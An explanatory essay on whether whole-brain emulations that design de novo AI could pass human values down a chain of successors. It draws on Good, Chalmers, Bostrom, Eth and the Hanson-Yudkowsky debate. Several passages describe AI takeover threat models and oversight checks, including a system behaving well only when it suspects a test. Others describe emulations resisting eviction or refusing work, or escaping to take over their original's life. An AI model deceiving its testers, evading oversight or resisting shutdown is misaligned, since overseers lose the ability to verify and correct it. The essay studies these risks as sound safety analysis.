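# Brain Emulation, AI Designing AI, and the Problem of Verifying Successors' Values

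## The argument in steps and the terms it uses

Whole-brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for copying a particular person's brain into software, in enough detail that the software behaves as that person would. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss it partly as a conceivable route to AI with human abilities, and partly because it looks comparatively safe, since a copy of a decent person would presumably start out with that person's values. There is an argument that this safety might not last once the copy begins to design AI of its own.

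Suppose a laboratory scans the brain of an AI researcher and runs the result on a computer. The copy has the researcher's memories, opinions and skills, but it needs a very expensive machine, so the laboratory asks it for a cheaper way to get work of the same quality. After some months the copy delivers a design for a new system that is not a copy of anybody's brain. The copy wants the new system to care about people as the researcher does, and tests it as well as it can. The laboratory builds the system, finds it better at AI research than the copy, and asks it to design something cheaper and better still. Several rounds later a very capable system is running, and nobody is sure whether it still cares about people. The copy worked only on the first of these new systems and may not understand the latest one at all.

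The reasoning behind this story has six premises and a conclusion:

1. People can emulate a human brain.
2. The emulation starts with roughly human values.
3. The emulation can design AI, and somebody will ask it to, because an emulation is costly to run and hard to improve.
4. The AI it designs is not a copy of a brain, so that AI does not inherit human values by copying.
5. The designer cannot fully verify the values of the AI it has designed.
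6. The new AI becomes the next designer, and nobody outside the chain checks its work.
7. Therefore, confidence in the latest system's values falls with each generation.

In this argument, a system's values are the goals and preferences that steer what it does, including in situations new to it. A successor is the system a designer creates, and a generation is one step in the chain, from a designer to its successor. Verification means establishing, by proof, inspection or test, that a system has the values its designer intended.

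### Where the pieces come from

No single text contains all seven steps. The oldest part of the argument is the chain of designers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quoted the passage in *The Singularity* but stopped just before this condition.

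The condition applies to the first machine. Good's only comment on the later ones was that ultraintelligent machines would design them all, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This is close to premise 5, but Good was describing the ignorance of a human onlooker, while premise 5 attributes ignorance to the designer. That stronger claim needs its own support, since a machine might understand its successor perfectly well even if no human does.

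Good also considered one way the chain could stop. He recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could keep acquiring new equipment until it had improved itself "out of all recognition". Progress would then continue, but the problem of verifying values would remain within a single machine, which would have to make sure that each enlarged version of itself still wanted the same things.

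Good's chain starts with an ultraintelligent machine rather than an emulation. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry that learns from positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor teaching it much as one teaches a child. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a human being would cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron, and doubted that anyone would put up more than about a hundred million pounds.

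A later paper, Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), makes the link from emulation to AI design explicit. It presents a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how a nuclear plant could fail, for the case in which AI seizes control from humanity. One branch lists ways people might build a first system capable of making better systems, and emulation is among them. Barrett and Baum reason that human brains can design AI, so an emulation "presumably could also design AIs". The diagram includes no probabilities, so it does not estimate how likely people are to build the first such system this way.

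This inference is hard to fault. If the software behaves as an AI researcher would, it does AI research, because that is part of how an AI researcher behaves. A bad emulation might lose this ability while keeping simpler ones, but then premise 1 has failed. Barrett and Baum add that an emulation could improve itself by running on more and faster hardware, which biological brains cannot readily do. This would make it faster but not necessarily more intelligent, and Chalmers doubts that emulation is an "extendible method", his term for a method that people can easily improve to get more intelligence.

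### Emulation, de novo AI and brain-inspired AI

Premise 4 depends on a distinction between kinds of AI. Daniel Eth's 2017 paper *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* separates three kinds by their relation to the brain: AI that emulates a particular human brain, AI built from the ground up, and AI that loosely follows the brain's principles.

The scanned researcher is an emulation. Barrett and Baum list three steps for making one: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital representation of its network of neurons, and simulating that network on a computer. How exact the copy must be is a matter of choice. Chalmers asks for enough internal detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behavior, while Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe systems that mirror the brain's causal structure "to a selected level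 of detail". Bradley and Saad also give a borderline case, a fictional emulation named Emma. Her makers start from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers and adjust the result, over millions of years of simulated time, until it thinks coherently. Emma has a humanlike mind but no original whose values she could share, so premise 2 would need a different defense for her than for a copy of one known person.

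The large language models behind today's chatbots are de novo AI. Their engineers chose an architecture and a training procedure rather than scanning a brain, and whatever values the models have came from training. The distinction is slightly blurred because artificial neural networks take their name and some early ideas from biology, but nothing in these models corresponds to a particular person's neurons.

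Engineers might build a brain-inspired AI by working out how the human cortex learns and reasons, then making a machine that works the same way but lacks whatever makes people afraid or fond of their children. Barrett and Baum describe nearly this case, a system with human patterns of cognition but without human motivations. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), treats brain inspiration as a matter of degree. Very close copying gives an emulation, while copying only a few key insights about brains may give an AI very unlike a human. Eth's paper reports Bostrom's view that brain-inspired AI is the least safe of the three kinds, and notes that it would be messier than de novo AI and so harder to align with its makers' chosen values.

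In the story, the copy designed a de novo system. A brain-inspired design would also have satisfied premise 4, and might have been more treacherous, because people could easily assume that a machine that reasons like a person also cares like one. Premise 4 rules out only the automatic inheritance of human values through copying. The designer can still give a successor human values by writing them in or by training. Barrett and Baum distinguish two ways this can go wrong. The designer can choose a goal that turns out to be unsafe, or choose a safe one but make a mistake in building the system.

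### Values that change and values that nobody can check

Three claims about such a chain are easy to confuse: that values do change along it, that they might change, and that nobody could tell if they had.

The claim that values do change is a prediction. "Value drift" usually means a change that nobody intended, so it would not cover an emulation that thinks hard about ethics and deliberately gives its successor better values than its own. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 forum post whose author is hopeful about emulation, refers to drift in this sense when it describes the possibility that an emulation's successors stop caring about the original person as "an unintended failure on the emulation's part". Showing that drift does happen would take evidence from real generations of systems, or a theory good enough to replace that evidence.

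Chalmers claims only that values might change. Even if people approve of the first system's values, he writes, there is no guarantee that those values will survive through to a superintelligence. He gives two ways they could be lost. In a crisis, a system might have to create a powerful successor at once, with no time to get its values right. And even if every system in the chain tries to preserve the values, creating a successor can have unforeseen consequences. This claim is hard to deny but not very alarming on its own, because people accept the possibility of failure when inspectors can find the faults, as they do with bridges.

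The claim that nobody could tell whether values had drifted is about the methods available for finding out what a system values, and it can be true even if no drift has occurred. Suppose the tenth system in the chain has exactly the researcher's values, but neither its designer nor anyone else can show that it does. The argument's conclusion still holds in full, because it is about how confident anyone can be in the system's values. Now suppose the third system comes out indifferent to human survival, but the designer notices this in testing, and the laboratory scraps the system and tries again. Values have drifted in this case, but it matters little because the designer caught the change.

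The argument assumes that values could change and that no one can check whether they have, but it doesn't predict that they will. This makes it harder to refute than a forecast of disaster, because a long run of well-behaved systems doesn't answer it unless good behavior is a reliable sign of good values. The conclusion is also more modest than it first appears, since a system that warrants little confidence may still be fine.

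Barrett and Baum make a related distinction between remedies. Goal stability means that an AI keeps the same goals through every round of improvement, while goal safety means that the final system has safe goals, whatever goals the early systems had. They labelled the logic gate joining such measures in their diagram "AND/OR?" because they were unsure whether one measure would be enough. The argument from emulation relies mostly on goal stability, because the good start granted in Premise 2 is worth little if later systems don't preserve it.

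Most of the dispute is about premises 5 and 6. LessWrong's *AGI chaining* describes Stuart Armstrong's proposal for keeping control of advanced AI, which has the same structure as the argument but reaches the opposite conclusion. People may be unable to understand the most advanced AI well enough to trust it, but they can understand and trust the first AI in a chain where each AI verifies the next. Armstrong's chain differs from the worrying one only in whether each designer can verify the AI it builds.

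Premise 6 rules out the other possibility, a check from outside. Emma's story illustrates what one might involve. Her makers place her in virtual situations that set her values against humanity's interests, and let her believe that she has escaped into the real world and could copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her parameters and test her again. One stage takes about ten million years of Emma's subjective time and just under two calendar years. Bradley and Saad wrote the story to show how badly such a process could wrong her, not as a forecast. Still, Emma begins as roughly her testers' equal, and human testers would no longer have that parity after a few generations of ever more capable AI designers.

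### The evidence for each premise

Philosophical argument can partly support premise 1. Chalmers reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it, and that an emulation would amount to human-level AI. He grants that someone who thinks nonphysical processes help drive behavior could resist this argument. Judging whether anyone will actually emulate a brain requires measurements of real brains and expert estimates. Bradley and Saad call progress so far "modest" compared with that of mainstream AI. Premise 2 has to rely on argument and thought experiment because there is no human emulation to examine. Chalmers thinks emulations would probably share the basic values of their human sources, with some differences due to their new circumstances.

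Premise 3 combines a claim that is almost true by logic, that a good copy of an AI researcher can do AI research, with a guess about economics. Reports from AI companies are relevant to the guess because they show how readily people hand the design of AI to AI when it is good enough to help. They are also relevant to premise 6 because they describe how much humans still steer and check the work. Premise 4 is mostly a matter of definition, though experiments can show what one model passes on to a later model that learns from it.

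Two literatures address premise 5. One consists of formal proofs about what an agent can establish about an agent it builds, and the other of experiments in which researchers try to identify an AI model's actual goals. The step to the conclusion depends on how doubts combine over many generations, which is partly a matter of arithmetic and partly of whether a later check can catch an earlier mistake.

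The experiments bear on the argument only by analogy, because no existing AI model began as an emulated brain. The analogy is stronger for the first successor and later generations, which are de novo AI like today's models. If a method fails to reveal what a present-day model values, that is some reason to doubt it would work on these successors. The analogy is weaker for the first link, where the designer is a copy of a human being and has first-hand experience of human values.

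## Why an emulated brain would design a different kind of AI

In the story, the laboratory asks for a new design because the copied researcher is expensive to run. Premise 3 requires such requests to be likely in general, not only in one laboratory with a tight budget. The argument for this is that making an emulation more accurate does not make it smarter, and that a mind designed for computers would probably do the same work for less money.

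### Why accuracy stops helping

Chalmers doubts that emulation is extendible, meaning that improving the method would produce greater intelligence. He has the same doubt about biological reproduction, which produces human-level intelligence, because getting better at sex doesn't give people more intelligent children. A poor emulation of a physicist might be confused or forgetful, and a better scan could fix that, but once the copy thinks as the physicist does, more accuracy wouldn't make it more intelligent. Engineers who have made a mind with a learning algorithm can try to make a more intelligent one by improving the algorithm or training for longer.

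Emulation could still speed up progress in other ways. Emulated researchers on fast hardware might find a design for smarter-than-human AI sooner than people would, and engineers might modify the emulated brains or study them to learn how thinking works. Chalmers concludes that some other path will have to supplement emulation. A laboratory might be content with speed alone, though, if it could get a thousand years of a good researcher's work in one year. Modified emulations are a borderline case, because a few changes leave a recognizable copy of someone, but after enough changes it is hard to claim that the result got its values by copying.

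Chalmers argues by induction that an extendible method leads to a long chain of increasingly intelligent systems. In his argument, AI(1) is the first system more intelligent than any human, AI(0) is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later AI(n+1) is a system that AI(n) creates and that exceeds AI(n) by at least δ. If every AI(n) creates an AI(n+1), intelligence rises by at least δ each generation, and enough generations lead to a system as far beyond the cleverest human as humans are beyond mice. The argument assumes there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's word for anything that stops a system from using its abilities, such as a war or a lack of interest.

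The step from n to n+1 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He raises the main objection himself, that a 10 percent gain might lead to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. However long that chain runs, the gains would total no more than 20 percent, or about 21 percent if each compounds on the last. At a steady 10 percent per generation, intelligence would double within eight generations and pass a hundred times its starting level in 49, but the first generation's gain would be the same in both cases.

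The AI researcher Drew McDermott pressed this objection, and Chalmers answered that McDermott had overlooked the definition, under which each step is at least δ. This is correct but doesn't settle much, because once the gains shrink below δ, no further system meets the definition. Chalmers has a more substantial answer, which is that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who was somewhat cleverer than the average person and designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This shows that abler people design better things, but not that they can design minds that exceed their own by any particular margin. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument, though he points out that the thesis need not hold forever, or for every kind of system.

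An audience member at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of the intelligence explosion argument. If we could train a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suspects that the limits of the human brain would stop this quickly. An emulation has the same limits, so training one to be cleverer is closer to teaching than to AI design. This gives an ambitious laboratory another reason to want a different kind of mind.

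The argument about values depends less on the proportionality thesis than Chalmers's argument does. If each gain in capability is smaller than the last and they total 20 percent, the final system in the chain is only a little more capable than the copied researcher, who might still be able to examine it. If the gains continue, the latest system will soon be far more capable than anyone who could check it. But even if the gains shrink, a designer could fail to understand a mind no cleverer than its own.

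### The price of keeping the brain's design

An emulation has to reproduce how a brain works, including any inefficiencies. A company that uses emulations therefore risks losing business to one whose systems do the same work on less hardware.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* favors emulation but still expects this problem. It proposes training a program to imitate one person, using recordings from the person's brain as well as their behavior, until the program amounts to an emulation. The post concedes that this would almost certainly scale worse than current ways of training AI, and calls the extra cost of a system one can trust an "alignment tax". If an emulation always cost ten times as much as an equally capable rival, many people might pay, since they would sooner trust a copy of themselves than a chatbot. But the post's guess is that the tax is "more than a constant factor",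 because brains are poor at rapidly improving their own design. The ratio might then grow from ten to a thousand in a few years, and few customers would keep paying.

A commenter on the post imagined two competing companies. Corporation A uses only uploaded humans. Corporation B builds minds that can hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven, and that can split into several personas and merge again, whether or not the result is still compatible with a human brain. The author replied that regulators might put Corporation B out of business, that emulations might learn to improve themselves until they were at almost no disadvantage, or that a small team of early emulations might take some decisive action. Regulation would answer the objection if it worked everywhere. But self-improvement brings back the original problem, because an emulation rebuilt to compete with Corporation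 B's minds is itself a successor whose values somebody has to check.

The author accepts this too. Emulations could safely write ordinary software tools, because they would understand how the tools work, but such tools probably wouldn't reduce the tax much. So somebody must eventually solve a form of the tiling problem, which is roughly how to build an agent whose successors keep its goals. This concession is good evidence for premise 3, since the author would presumably prefer not to make it.

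### How soon emulations would build something else

The economist Robin Hanson expects the arrival of emulations to be less abrupt. In 2008, he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online how fast AI would progress. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange, including guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very fast.

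In Hanson's scenario, dozens of groups try to build an emulation once a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most fail within a decade. The group that succeeds is probably no more than about a year ahead of its rivals. It then works mainly on making the emulation cheaper, cutting corners while checking that it stays sane. Hanson expects this to reduce costs by several orders of magnitude before the easy savings run out. Sales begin when an emulation costs much less than a skilled worker's wages. Regulators and customers take months or years to adjust, and the economy settles into a faster rate of growth.

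If Hanson is right about the savings, a company could get cheaper workers for some time without a new kind of mind. Yudkowsky didn't believe that anyone could save so much without understanding the emulation well enough to write de novo AI. He wrote that making an emulated bird vastly more efficient without knowing how it works is a much stronger claim than emulating the whole bird. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably contain far more detail than they needed. This seems right for the early savings, since engineers can remove some chemical detail and see whether the copy still behaves normally, but they can't keep doing this once they reach the detail that matters. In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares brain emulation to running an old program on a new computer, which people can do without understanding the program. Emulation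 is easier to achieve if it doesn't require understanding the brain, but achieving it that way doesn't teach anyone how to redesign what they have copied.

Shulman thought emulations would get that knowledge quickly, and sketched a model of the feedback. Let s be the stock of knowledge, in researcher-years spent improving emulation software, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

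ds/dt = h × e(s),

because the researchers are themselves emulations and each improvement lets the same hardware run more of them. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes each interval a tenth as long. If e stops rising, knowledge grows only in a straight line. Shulman expected the leading project to obtain a great deal of hardware, probably from a government, and to run millions of researchers on a problem where thousands had been making steady progress.

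Hanson argued that this overstated the leader's advantage. The firm would give up rental income on every emulation it kept for its own research, so that research would not be cheap, and rivals would learn from its leaks. This is a good objection to the idea that one project would pull far ahead, but a weaker one to the idea that research as a whole would speed up, because leaks spread improvements to more researchers.

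Shulman also asked when AI that isn't copied from a brain would enter Hanson's scenario. He imagined emulated experts who fit a hundred years of study into eight hours, then split into a million copies running a thousand times faster than a human. In a month those copies would do about 83 million years of work, and Shulman asked whether they could really fail to build a superhuman AI. Hanson had said that he expected, from his own experience in AI, that the remaining problems in redesigning minds would be very hard. But he replied that the post assumed emulation without other forms of machine intelligence, and that other scenarios would need other posts. Because the scenario leaves out the event that premise 3 predicts, it can't be evidence against that premise. In the Scientific American interview, Hanson describes the "age of em" as a period that ends when the economy changes again. The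 dispute is mostly about how long the emulations' period would last and who would control it. On Shulman's timescale, people would have little chance to intervene before the first successor was built.

### Two dangerous changes instead of one

If emulations would eventually build de novo AI, starting with emulation postpones the danger of that AI without removing it. Nick Bostrom calls the later change from emulation to de novo AI the second transition. He reasons that de novo AI is ultimately more powerful because it doesn't have to keep the brain's architecture, so humanity will have to face it at some point. Starting with emulation would therefore expose people to two dangerous transitions, instead of the one they would face if de novo AI came first.

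*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of this part of Bostrom's book, gives his reasons why the second transition might go better than it otherwise would. The emulations would already be numerous and fast, so the new AI would be less of a leap. They might also be cleverer than biological humans, and a smaller mental gap between the AI and its controllers should make control easier. The leading emulation project might also be far enough ahead to build de novo AI without much interference. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its overall effect on risk is unclear once the second is included.

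Suppose, for illustration, that biological humans who built de novo AI directly would face a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and that the arrival of emulations carries its own 5 percent chance. If emulations were no better than humans at building de novo AI, the total risk across both transitions would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24 percent, so emulation would have made things worse. If they halved the later risk to 10 percent, the total would be 14.5 percent. To bring the total below 20 percent, emulations would have to cut the later risk below about 15.8 percent, a reduction of roughly a fifth. This calculation leaves out Bostrom's further worry that work on emulation might produce brain-inspired AI before it produced a proper copy of a brain.

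### Eth's case for emulations as designers

Daniel Eth thinks emulations could remove enough of the danger. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, he agrees that the shift from emulations to de novo AI is a much bigger risk than the arrival of emulations. He considers emulations themselves fairly safe because brains tolerate small errors, psychiatrists have some idea how to recognize antisocial tendencies, and none of the seven billion human-level minds that already exist has taken over the world.

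People could choose whose brains to scan for the emulations that would design the AI. Eth expects them to favor clever and ethical candidates, since more people would want to upload someone better than themselves than someone worse. Hanson estimates that the copies could think perhaps a thousand times faster than their originals. They could also modify themselves more easily than biological humans can. Every modification would risk value drift, but they would presumably avoid changes that made them into people they didn't want to be. A well-coordinated group from many cultures might even arrive at roughly what humanity would want if it had thought for longer.

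Eth also thinks emulations could help teach the new AI. Some researchers hope that AI can learn human values by observing people and getting feedback from them, and a fast emulation could give far more feedback in a day than a biological person could. Another proposal is to connect an AI to a human nervous system, so that the person supplies the wishes and the AI carries them out. Engineers could do this more easily with a virtual brain, which might also be fast enough to keep up with the AI. Eth adds that if a team of such emulations couldn't build a safe de novo AI, biological humans would be even less likely to manage it.

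Eth sums up his view of the three kinds of AI in a graph of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. Safety falls as systems become more brainlike, because they get messier, but it rises steeply near the end, because a system very close to a human brain already contains human values. The resulting curve is shaped like a J, with de novo AI at a middling height, brain-inspired AI at the bottom of the dip, and emulation at the top. The graph represents Eth's reasoning rather than any measurements, and it shows only the expected safety of each kind of system itself, not of the successors it might design. A chain that began with an emulation would start at the top of the J, but its first de novo successor would be back at the other end. Eth's reply therefore has to rest on the skill of the designers rather than on the emulation's high position on the curve.

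Eth acknowledges that the careful choice of ethical people may not last, because employers in Hanson's picture of an emulation economy copy whichever workers are most profitable. Hanson expects typical emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and he sees weak evidence that they would coordinate better. But he also expects fiercer competition, which might lead firms racing to build de novo AI to treat safeguards as optional.

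Even if the people involved are good and nobody is racing, a better designer of AI isn't automatically better at verifying it. Some checking mostly takes time, such as reading test results or trying a system in more situations, and an emulation with a thousand times as many working hours would do much more of it. Other checking needs a method that may not exist yet. If a system behaved well whenever it suspected a test, and nobody could distinguish this from real goodwill, running the test more often wouldn't help anyone tell the difference. Fast emulations might invent the missing method, which is probably the best hope in Eth's argument, but they would have to do so before building the system.

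Emulations' speed would also help them build more capable systems. If they spent most of their extra time on design, the gap between what they could build and what they could understand might widen. The smaller mental gap that Bostrom hopes for depends on emulations stopping at systems only slightly more capable than themselves.

Another emulation is easier to check in one important way, because people can start from an earlier copy of the same mind that they already trust. The methods Shulman described in the debate for keeping a government's emulations loyal all rely on such a copy. The government might test copies to destruction, scan their digital brains, restore them regularly from saved versions, and have the earlier versions examine the effect of every change. A de novo successor has no such copy, and the emulation that designed it is built too differently to serve as one. Eth's advantages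 also apply most strongly to the first successor. After that, the designer is no longer an emulation, and the copied researcher can help only as a checker.

### Whether emulations could refuse

Emulations would have human motives, so they might decline to build successors. Chalmers thinks unwillingness and deliberate prevention are the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Emulations would have selfish as well as cautious reasons to refuse. The blog post *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* gives the example of an older Microsoft engineer in 1990 who wants to influence the software of 2016. That engineer should hope that Microsoft's frameworks stay dominant, because with a new framework, more would be redesigned from scratch and less of the old work would survive. An emulation would have a similar reason to hope that minds like its own stay in use.

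In a harsher example from Shulman, a server farm runs millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, all expert in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of another programmer, Bob, can do the work more cheaply, and the owner prepares to evict the Alices, which would end their existence. Shulman doubts that they would accept this peacefully. De novo AI would threaten every emulation that works for a living, including the Bobs.

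But a single refusal would achieve very little. The employer could ask another copy, restore a version from before the doubts began, or scan somebody more willing. Refusal would work only if every emulation capable of the job refused, and biological engineers did too. Governments might not want it to work. Miller described the American and Chinese militaries as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer to go slowly but each does better by taking risks, whatever the other does. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might try to prevent advanced AI, the consensus was that it wouldn't, because that would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

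Copies of the same person might find it easier to keep an agreement than strangers do. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favor groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Hanson was skeptical of such loyalty in the debate, and asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. Even if copies of Alice were perfectly loyal to each other, their loyalty would not bind copies of Bob. The pact would need to hold between groups, and tightly united groups might compete even harder with each other.

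Chalmers suggests giving early systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people can study each generation before allowing the next. He calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admits that it is far from foolproof. It is harder with an emulation, because nobody can write an aversion into a copied brain without knowing how brains store aversions. The makers would have to scan people who already had the aversion and hope that it lasted.

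The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" that would prevent anyone from building more advanced AI until people understood the risks. Chalmers replied that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary system would probably exist by the time the nanny was ready. A huge, coordinated worldwide project might avoid this, but one breakaway group could still ruin it.

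*Alignment as uploading with more steps* favors a pause on the more dangerous kinds of AI, during which emulations could do alignment research perhaps a hundred times faster than people do now. It expresses doubt that a very long pause is possible, because cheaper computing makes a pause harder and harder to enforce. The pause might not need to be long, since emulations working at that speed would do a century of research in a year. But anyone who broke the pause and had their own emulations could do a century of work on building a successor in the same year.

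## Whether the first emulation would share human values

Eth's hopes for emulations as designers, and the hopes for a pause, depend on emulations caring about people. If the copied researcher turns out indifferent or cruel, there is little reason to expect the systems it designs to be kinder. An emulation that wants what one person wanted on the day of the scan might still be dangerous, and its wants might change. These possibilities cast doubt on Premise 2, which can look like the safest step in the argument because a copy of a person ought to want what the person wants.

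### Bostrom's three advantages

*Superintelligence 27* gives three advantages that emulations might have over de novo AI, along with Bostrom's answers.

The first argument for brain emulation is that people already understand how human minds behave. Bostrom answers that they have much less idea how a modified emulation would behave, and that engineers can carefully design a de novo AI to be understandable. His second point now looks optimistic, since today's leading de novo systems are produced by training rather than built from a plan that anyone can read.

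The second advantage is that emulations would inherit human values, which is premise 2. Bostrom replies that an emulation might have to be a more exact copy to preserve someone's values than to be a useful worker. He adds that humans often aren't very nice, so it isn't clear that human nature is a good template.

The third is a slower takeoff, meaning a slower rise from human ability to something far beyond it. Emulations might need so much hardware that nobody could run millions of them at once, or they might be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. Bostrom thinks it is unclear whether the takeoff would be slower. A slow takeoff would give people more time to correct mistakes, but it would also make it more likely that many rival powers share the world, which he thinks is bad. Competition between them also matters for premise 2, because it could change which emulations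 survive.

### One person's values

A scan copies one brain, so at best the emulation has one person's values. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* rejects the phrase "human values" as Platonism and advocates only aligning one AI with one person. It defines *weak upload sufficiency* as the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. *Strong upload sufficiency* is the claim that the two can be almost perfectly aligned, even to the point where the emulation acts purely as an agent for what the original wanted before the scan.

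The author is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one is roughly true of some people but not all. To illustrate the weak claim, the author imagines that an emulation of a randomly chosen, psychologically normal woman comes to control the world. If the emulation had a comfortable environment and secure hardware, it would guard the original woman carefully and try to improve her life.

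This is good news for her, but not necessarily for everyone else. A tyrant's emulation might be devoted to the tyrant. A commenter on the post recalls meeting a chief executive who was charming and almost completely amoral, and mentions distant ancestors who already had religious freedom but left to build communities where nobody could disagree. Perfect copies of such people would be dangerous because they would have the same values as the originals.

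Emulations of ordinary people might be a problem too. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that very clever uploads would find a way to take all the income from biological humans, who would then die out unless the uploads chose to support them. Emulations could do this without losing any human value, because people have often treated outsiders just as badly. So premise 2 has to mean that the emulation cares about people in general, including people unlike itself. Many humans do, but having a human brain doesn't guarantee it.

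The article also warns that uploads might not be conscious. This is a separate worry, because an unconscious copy could still protect people if its goals led it to. But if unconscious copies replaced humanity, everything that makes life worth living might disappear even though the copies behaved well.

### Choosing whom to scan

If the emulation's values depend on the person emulated, choosing that person carefully should help. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) compare this choice to deciding what sort of god we would like to have. They look for lessons in how people have chosen astronauts, judges and the first DNA donors.

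The project would seek volunteers between 21 and 65 who are compassionate, cheerful about humanity and not very interested in power. It would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for violent crime, or a diagnosis such as schizophrenia or antisocial personality disorder. It would also exclude its own staff and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer. Applicants would fill in questionnaires, and the finalists would live with each other and the researchers for as long as the project could afford, to show how they behave when they aren't trying to impress anyone.

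The long stay is probably the best part of this plan, but some of the other criteria might backfire. Feygin and her coauthors look for a passive, conflict-averse person, who might find it hard to refuse when the laboratory asks for a successor that seems unsafe. They also want the questionnaires to be rather tedious, to screen out people who aren't interested enough. This would keep the people who most want to be first, including any who want power and are good at hiding it. And if the first scans destroy the brain, the volunteers will be people willing to accept an extreme risk, and that may not be the best temperament for deciding whether a new AI is safe.

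Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload a team of AI safety researchers together, in case one of them goes rogue. The uploading post likewise favors uploading more than ten people, so that the others can band together against any "evil sociopaths". Suppose one in a hundred people who pass the screening is still dangerous. Uploading ten people instead of one raises the chance of including at least one dangerous person from 1 percent to 9.6 percent, but the chance of a dangerous majority is only about one in five billion. A team is therefore much safer than a single upload if a decent majority can restrain the rest, but more dangerous if one bad member can cause a disaster.

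The calculation assumes that the screening errors are independent, but they would not be if every candidate had learned to fool the same test. It also assumes that emulations with decent values stay in the majority, but an emulation that gets enough hardware can copy itself until it outnumbers the other nine.

### How a good copy could go wrong

Even if the laboratory chooses a good person to emulate, the copy could lose its scruples while keeping its skills, because engineers are more likely to notice and fix lost skills. Somebody will look for the fault if an emulated programmer writes code that fails, but nobody may notice for years if it is slightly less troubled by lying than it used to be. Alcohol has a similar effect on people, who can often talk and work after a few drinks but do things they would normally be ashamed of. According to comments published by the McGovern Institute, a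 brain research center at MIT, there is no scientific consensus on what counts as a "good enough" emulation.

Training a program to imitate someone, as the uploading post proposes, has its own version of this problem. Yudkowsky compares such a program to an alien actress who must be smarter than the person she plays. The program has to estimate how likely the person was to do each possible thing, which is harder than simulating the person and producing one thing they might do. Training could therefore produce a clever predictor with its own goals, which behaves like the person only while it is predicting. The post accepts this argument but suggests that the problem could be avoided by also giving the program recordings from the person's brain. These would make prediction much easier, and simulating the person might become the simplest way to predict. The trainers would then supply older and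 older recordings, so that the program couldn't just read off a choice the person had already made.

Even an exact copy would start to change as soon as it had experiences of its own. The author admits that, without deliberate countermeasures, an emulation would tend to drift from its original. It would have to keep studying the original just to know what she wants, and over time strong sufficiency would probably decline to weak sufficiency or perhaps something worse. This matters for the chain because the copy will have changed somewhat between being switched on and delivering the first design. If the design takes three months and the copy runs a thousand times faster than a human, it will have lived for 250 years by then.

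One commenter thinks the emulation would diverge quickly, since even ten years at normal speed changed the commenter's values. The author replies that people usually endorse how their values change, and that adult minds are fairly stable. Both of these replies rest on experience of ordinary lifetimes, since nobody has observed a human personality over 250 years.

Speed also makes an emulation lonely. At a thousand times human speed, it would wait almost 17 hours for a person to finish a one-minute answer. The laboratory could slow it down for conversations, but would lose much of the benefit of running it fast. It could also run a small group of emulations together so that they had company, but if their values drifted, they might well drift together, and then none of the emulations would notice.

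Editing could do more damage in less time. Engineers who don't understand the brain could make random changes to thousands of copies and keep those that score highest on an intelligence test. The test wouldn't measure kindness, so selection wouldn't preserve it. Long gaps between rounds would help, because the improved copies could study how to make the next changes more safely. But most random changes to a brain are harmful, so the method would create many damaged minds, and the people willing to use it might be less careful than others.

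Competition could change the values of emulations as a group even if no single emulation changed its mind. Suppose 1 percent of the copies for hire will do profitable but dishonest work, and employers copy them more than the others, so that their ratio to the rest grows by 20 percent with each round of hiring. The dishonest copies will be a majority after 26 rounds, or a little over two years if a round lasts a month, even if each of them is a faithful copy of a real person.

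Finally, people might treat the emulation so badly that it turns against them. The post's example is an original who makes the emulation work constantly for no reward, until it tries to escape and take over the original's life. Its author would never do this to a copy, and thinks torture could turn almost any emulation against its original. A company that had paid for the scan might be more willing to mistreat the emulation.

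### What happens to Emma

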